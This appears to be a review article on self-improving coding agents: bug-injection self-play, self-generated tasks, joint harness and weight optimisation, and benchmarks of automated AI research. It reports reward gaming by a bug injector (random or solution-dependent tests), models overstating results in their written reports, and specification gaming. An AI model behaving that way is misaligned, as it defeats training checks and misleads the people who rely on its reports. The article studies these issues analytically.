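A program runs the code to check each bug before the solver sees it. The injector's chosen tests must pass on the original code, and a minimum number must fail once the bug is in place. Some of those failures must disappear when the injector weakens the tests. The program also repairs the damaged files one at a time, and rejects the bug unless each repair makes at least one failing test pass. This stops the injector from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. The solver's copy has no project history, and the program restores the original test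 files before scoring the solver's repair, both to prevent cheating.

The injector's reward depends on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that fix the bug:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails a check} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The injector earns 0.775 for a bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it fixes four times. Harder bugs earn more, as long as the solver fixes them at least once. Eight attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty, so aiming for very hard bugs is risky. If the solver has a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time and the average reward is −0.28. At 25%, the average reward is 0.37. The average reward is highest for bugs that the solver fixes roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time.

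Failed repairs also become tasks. A wrong patch leaves the project broken in a new way, and the solver then has to start from that broken version. These bugs look more like the mistakes developers make than large deletions do.

### How well self-play worked

Wei and colleagues applied SSR to a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it also scored higher than a version trained with the same settings and projects but with human-prepared bug reports and tests. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, and the SSR solver was not trained on such descriptions, so the gain probably reflects better coding rather than familiarity with the task format.

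Adding a reward for difficulty barely improved the results over rewarding the injector only for valid bugs. The researchers suggest that one noisy number carries little information about what makes a bug hard. The injector's instructions mattered more. A plain request for bugs produced trivial one-line changes and the weakest training. Telling the injector to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing those bugs with ones that undo past improvements to the project worked best.

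Training the model both to plant bugs and to repair them also helped. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs improved less, and one trained only to plant bugs got worse.

### How self-play can stall

In chess, a stronger opponent forces a player to improve, but Wei and colleagues point out that a bug injector has easier ways to earn its reward. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. The difficulty would look nearly ideal, but the solver would learn nothing. Running the test repeatedly on the same code would expose this trick, but the injector could instead calculate the result from the solution's text. The result would still be arbitrary, but it would stay the same each time a given solution was tested.

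The injector could also use a more straightforward strategy, repeating one kind of bug and changing only its difficulty. For example, it might chain together more and more small faults, leaving the solver to practise nothing else. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the tasks on large and varied collections of real code, and limiting how far the injector drifts from its original instructions. They therefore don't expect unlimited self-play to work for coding as it has for board games.

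### Building tasks from past attempts

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) aims new tasks at the agent's weaknesses. A language model reads the agent's successful and failed attempts and writes short documents called skills. Each describes a recurring pattern, when it applies and what steps to take. If the agent often submits without rerunning the failing test, as in attempt C at the date bug, the model might write a skill about confirming a fix. The agent then receives a project and a skill, and writes a repair task that exercises the skill.

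Each task has to pass four checks. It must have the right format, refer to files and functions that exist, and have tests that run reliably. The tests must also fail on the broken code and pass on at least one valid repair.

A valid task may still teach nothing useful, so the method also rewards the agent for tasks that push training in a helpful direction:

$$R = v \cdot \cos(g_{\text{task}}, G_{\text{trusted}})$$

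Here $v$ is 1 for a valid task and 0 otherwise, $g_{\text{task}}$ is the direction in which training on the new task would move the weights, and $G_{\text{trusted}}$ is the average direction for a fixed set of trusted tasks. The cosine is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Repeated variations on one narrow bug should earn less reward as they stop helping with the trusted tasks. The method depends on the trusted tasks representing the work people want the agent to do.

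Xiao and colleagues compared their method with several others, which they adapted to software tasks. They used each method to train Qwen3.5-9B for three rounds, with 12,000 new tasks per round. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the model began at 42.6%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 43.2% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Absolute-Zero | 44.2% | 45.0% | 44.4% |
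| Socratic-Zero | 45.2% | 46.4% | 45.8% |
| SSR | 44.2% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Socratic-SWE | 46.2% | 48.4% | 50.4% |

R-Zero rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts, but such agreement is a poor indicator of whether a patch works. Only SSR and Socratic-SWE improved in every round. SSR gained less than half as much as in its original experiment, perhaps because that experiment started from a model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

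The comparison fixes the number of accepted tasks, but not total compute. Socratic-SWE also runs a 27-billion-parameter model to write the skills, and uses several attempts at each task to estimate its training direction. The larger model wasn't essential, since the nine-billion-parameter agent reached a final score of 49.8% when it wrote its own skills. Without any skills, it scored 46.2%, slightly below SSR.

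These results don't show that self-made tasks are better than ordinary ones. *Agent Lightning v1.0* reported a 14.6-point gain from about 6,000 examples, nearly twice what Socratic-SWE gained with the same model from 36,000. The gap may have other causes, since the two experiments used different harnesses and training methods, but it points the opposite way from SSR's win over the version trained on human data. The main advantage of self-made tasks may be that agents can keep producing them when prepared tasks run out.

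### Updating the harness and the weights together

A better harness lets a model solve more tasks during training, which gives it more successes to learn from. The trained model may then make different mistakes and need a different harness, which is the argument for alternating between updating the harness and updating the model.

*HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes a cycle of building harnesses for a model, training the model on the resulting attempts, and rebuilding the harnesses for the new model. The paper tests only the first step and prepares data for the second. It keeps the model fixed and compares 65 harnesses, assembled from parts of four existing ones, on 100 programming problems. The best harness solved 52 problems, the standard one solved 50, and 23 of the new combinations solved none.

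Together, the 65 harnesses solved 79 problems, but much of the gain could come from having 65 chances. The standard harness solved 72 when it had ten attempts at each problem. Fan and Huang also turned 200 attempts at real software bugs into 438 training records. In one pair, the first patch fixes the reported bug but breaks two other tests, while the second breaks nothing. No model has been trained on these records, so HELIX doesn't show whether the cycle improves an agent.

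Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, completed two rounds of such a cycle, which they call Self-HPO. The harness comes first in each round:

1. The current model studies its failures on a set of tasks and proposes six harness revisions in turn. A program keeps the version that solves the most tasks.
2. The model trains with GRPO for 50 updates inside that harness.
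3. The tasks that the model never solved during training become the test set for the next harness search.

They started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the simple mini-SWE-agent harness and 2,484 training tasks with executable tests. They then combined harnesses and weights from different stages to find out where the gains came from. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Harness | Weights | Score |
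|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 61.0% |
| Original | After round 1 | 61.7% |
| After round 1 | After round 1 | 67.8% |
| After round 2 | Original | 64.5% |
| Original | After round 2 | 64.4% |
| After round 2 | After round 2 | 69.5% |

The final harness adds 3.5 points by itself, and the final weights add 3.4. Together they add 8.5, which is 1.6 more than the sum of their separate gains. Repeated evaluations of the same agent typically varied by about a point, so the extra 1.6 could be due to chance.

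The weights from round 1 depend much more on the harness. They added only 0.7 points in the original harness, but the agent scored 67.8% in the harness it had trained in. In the original harness, a model trained only in that harness reached 67.5%, while Self-HPO's final weights reached 64.4%. Some of what the model learned seems to work only with the new harness.

Updating both parts still gave the best overall result. Averaged over three benchmarks, the score rose from 57.8% to 60.1% with harness changes alone, 61.9% with training alone and 64.8% with both. One reason may be that the better harness left fewer groups of attempts in which every attempt failed, since GRPO can't learn from those groups. Late in training, their share fell to 6.5% with Self-HPO, compared with mostly 11% to 17% in the original harness.

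The score on SWE-bench Verified also improved, to 71.6%, when a stronger outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the harness changes. Many of the changes were simple safeguards, such as warning the agent before it ran out of turns, flagging empty patches, and prompting the agent to check function names against the project before submitting.

Other studies suggest that the best order depends on what limits the agent. *WHALE* (2026) trains the weights first and then searches for a harness. Small alternating updates did better than finishing one stage before starting the other. On search questions, a new harness alone could match the best result from training, but on maths problems it helped only after the weights had changed. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), harness changes dealt with failures in how the agent worked but not with failures in the content of its plans. The researchers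 say training should target those remaining failures.

Training doesn't necessarily move a harness's knowledge into the weights. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) found that when an agent was given the harness's rules during reinforcement learning, the knowledge stayed in the harness. That experiment used conversations with simulated customers, so the result may not hold for coding agents.

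### Inventing a training method

In all of these systems, people designed the training method and the agent worked within it. An agent that could design better methods would have much more control over its successors. Some models can already run existing methods, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a case in which a model did so with fairly vague instructions.

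Finding a new method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their written reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

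*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. It tests models on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code on a single graphics chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

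Efficiency was measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score, so a model that needs 20 hours when an expert needs 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between problems. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

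### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests ask for different things.

| | Epoch AI's test | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a training method | Get the best score on a set problem |
| Standard | A human method already known to work | The best expert attempt with the same computing time |
| Measure | Share of the human method's gain | Computing time needed for the same score |

A model can do well on TasteVal without a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 solutions submitted by AI researchers. It found that 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known technique. None contained a component that was missing from the published literature. Within 40 hours of computing time, choosing and combining known ideas was apparently the best strategy for everyone.

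Epoch AI's standard is also harder because it compares the models with a human success, whereas TasteVal's experts had to produce something on the spot. Other people may have tried many ideas that failed before that success.

The difference isn't entirely due to newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 is a close successor to the model that achieved 2% in Epoch AI's test. It was 1.68 times as efficient as the experts on the seven TasteVal problems it attempted, though the confidence interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes 1, which would mean equal efficiency.

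TasteVal also gives every participant quick and reliable scores, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. That drop could be chance with so few problems, and the experts had worked with the scores visible. But the models showed a related weakness elsewhere. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

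Other tests show similar strengths and limits. In one task from Vals AI's *RSI Index*, models have 24 hours and one graphics chip to build a program that compresses a given text. Claude Fable 5.2's program compressed the text to 1.2505 bits per byte, within 1% of the 1.2435 achieved by a strong existing program. When the AI company Prime Intellect had recent models run their own research without internet access, the winning ideas all resembled published ones.

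The latest models may be doing more than simple tuning. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, while Fable added new ideas to the leading solution.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

The AI company Anthropic reports in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). According to the filing, engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line.

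These numbers measure how much code the company produces and who writes it, not how fast its models improve. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is 90% even though the engineer writes as much as before. The extra code might include valuable experiments, but it could also include tools and tests that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads bears more directly on the question. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Modest rating errors wouldn't erase a rise that large. But the estimate doesn't show that the work would have gone worse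 or more slowly if a person had led it.

The share also depends on what is counted. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That is compatible with Claude leading about a quarter of the work if a few human decisions determine what many smaller ones are about. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates the automation of each separately, rather than giving one percentage for all of them.

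### What compounding would look like

Improvements compound if each one makes the next larger or reduces the time or resources it takes. A rising score alone doesn't show this, because an unchanged agent might also keep finding improvements. Suppose three agents start with a capability of 100 on a scale with no upper limit, and all gain 10 in the first round. After that, the first agent's gains halve each round, the second's stay at 10, and the third's are 10% of its current level.

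| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains halve | 100 | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 119.4 |
| Gains stay the same | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 |
| Gains compound | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 161.1 |

One round isn't enough to tell the three agents apart. After two rounds, compounding growth is only one point ahead of steady growth, a gap that the usual benchmark noise would hide. After five rounds, the lead is 11 points.

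Each round also needs the same budget, because gains from a larger budget could look like compounding. The experiment needs a control in which the original agent keeps making the improvements, as in the fixed-improver version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the improved agent is no better than the original at producing the next gain, the gains are adding up rather than compounding.

Few of the studies ran enough rounds to tell. Xiao and colleagues extended Socratic-SWE and their version of SSR to five rounds. The table shows how many points each round added on SWE-bench Verified.

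| System | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic-SWE | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| SSR, same experiment | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Self-HPO | 6.8 | 1.7 | – | – | – |

All three systems look more like the agent whose gains shrink. Some slowing is normal as scores approach a benchmark's maximum, but Socratic-SWE also gained a smaller share of the points still available, 6.3% in the first round and only 0.8% in the fifth. The remaining tasks are probably harder than the ones it solved first. Xiao and colleagues also blame their fixed pool of projects, which offered fewer new weaknesses to work on as training went on. Adding projects each round might sustain the gains, and would test whether the limit comes from the project pool or the training method.

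TasteVal shows that the research efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This isn't enough to establish compounding, because the companies behind the models also added people, data and compute between releases, and the trend doesn't separate the models' own contribution from these. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

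When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into a forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgment alone could set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency grows as quickly in large-scale research as on their small problems.

If improvements are compounding, it may be inside the companies, where a better model could help build its successor. Anthropic's figures are consistent with that, but they don't include a comparison showing how fast the research would have gone without that help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that AI could not yet design its successor without human help, but might be able to sooner than most institutions were ready for.

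### What still comes from people

People supply most of the tests, even in systems that make their own tasks. SSR's injector finds and removes tests that the project's developers wrote, though it isn't given a list of them. Socratic-SWE writes new tests, then relies on a trusted set of tasks to decide which lessons are useful. In TasteVal, the researchers spent about 30 hours designing and building each problem.

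They also decide what counts as an improvement. Every system here works towards a score that its designers chose, and TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving. Designers also choose the score in larger training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* presents its reinforcement learning as a step towards self-improvement, but Xiaomi's staff set the goals and designed the graders.

People also supply the compute. A standard SSR run used 512 GPUs, most of them to generate attempts. None of the agents could obtain more hardware or decide whether another round was worth running.

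Self-HPO's program automatically selects the best of the proposed harnesses, but the researchers chose the method, the starting model and the tasks. Relying on people for selection is an old limitation. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues' survey of self-improving agents, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Coding agents can now use executable tests for much of this selection, but an agent choosing between research directions often has no such test.
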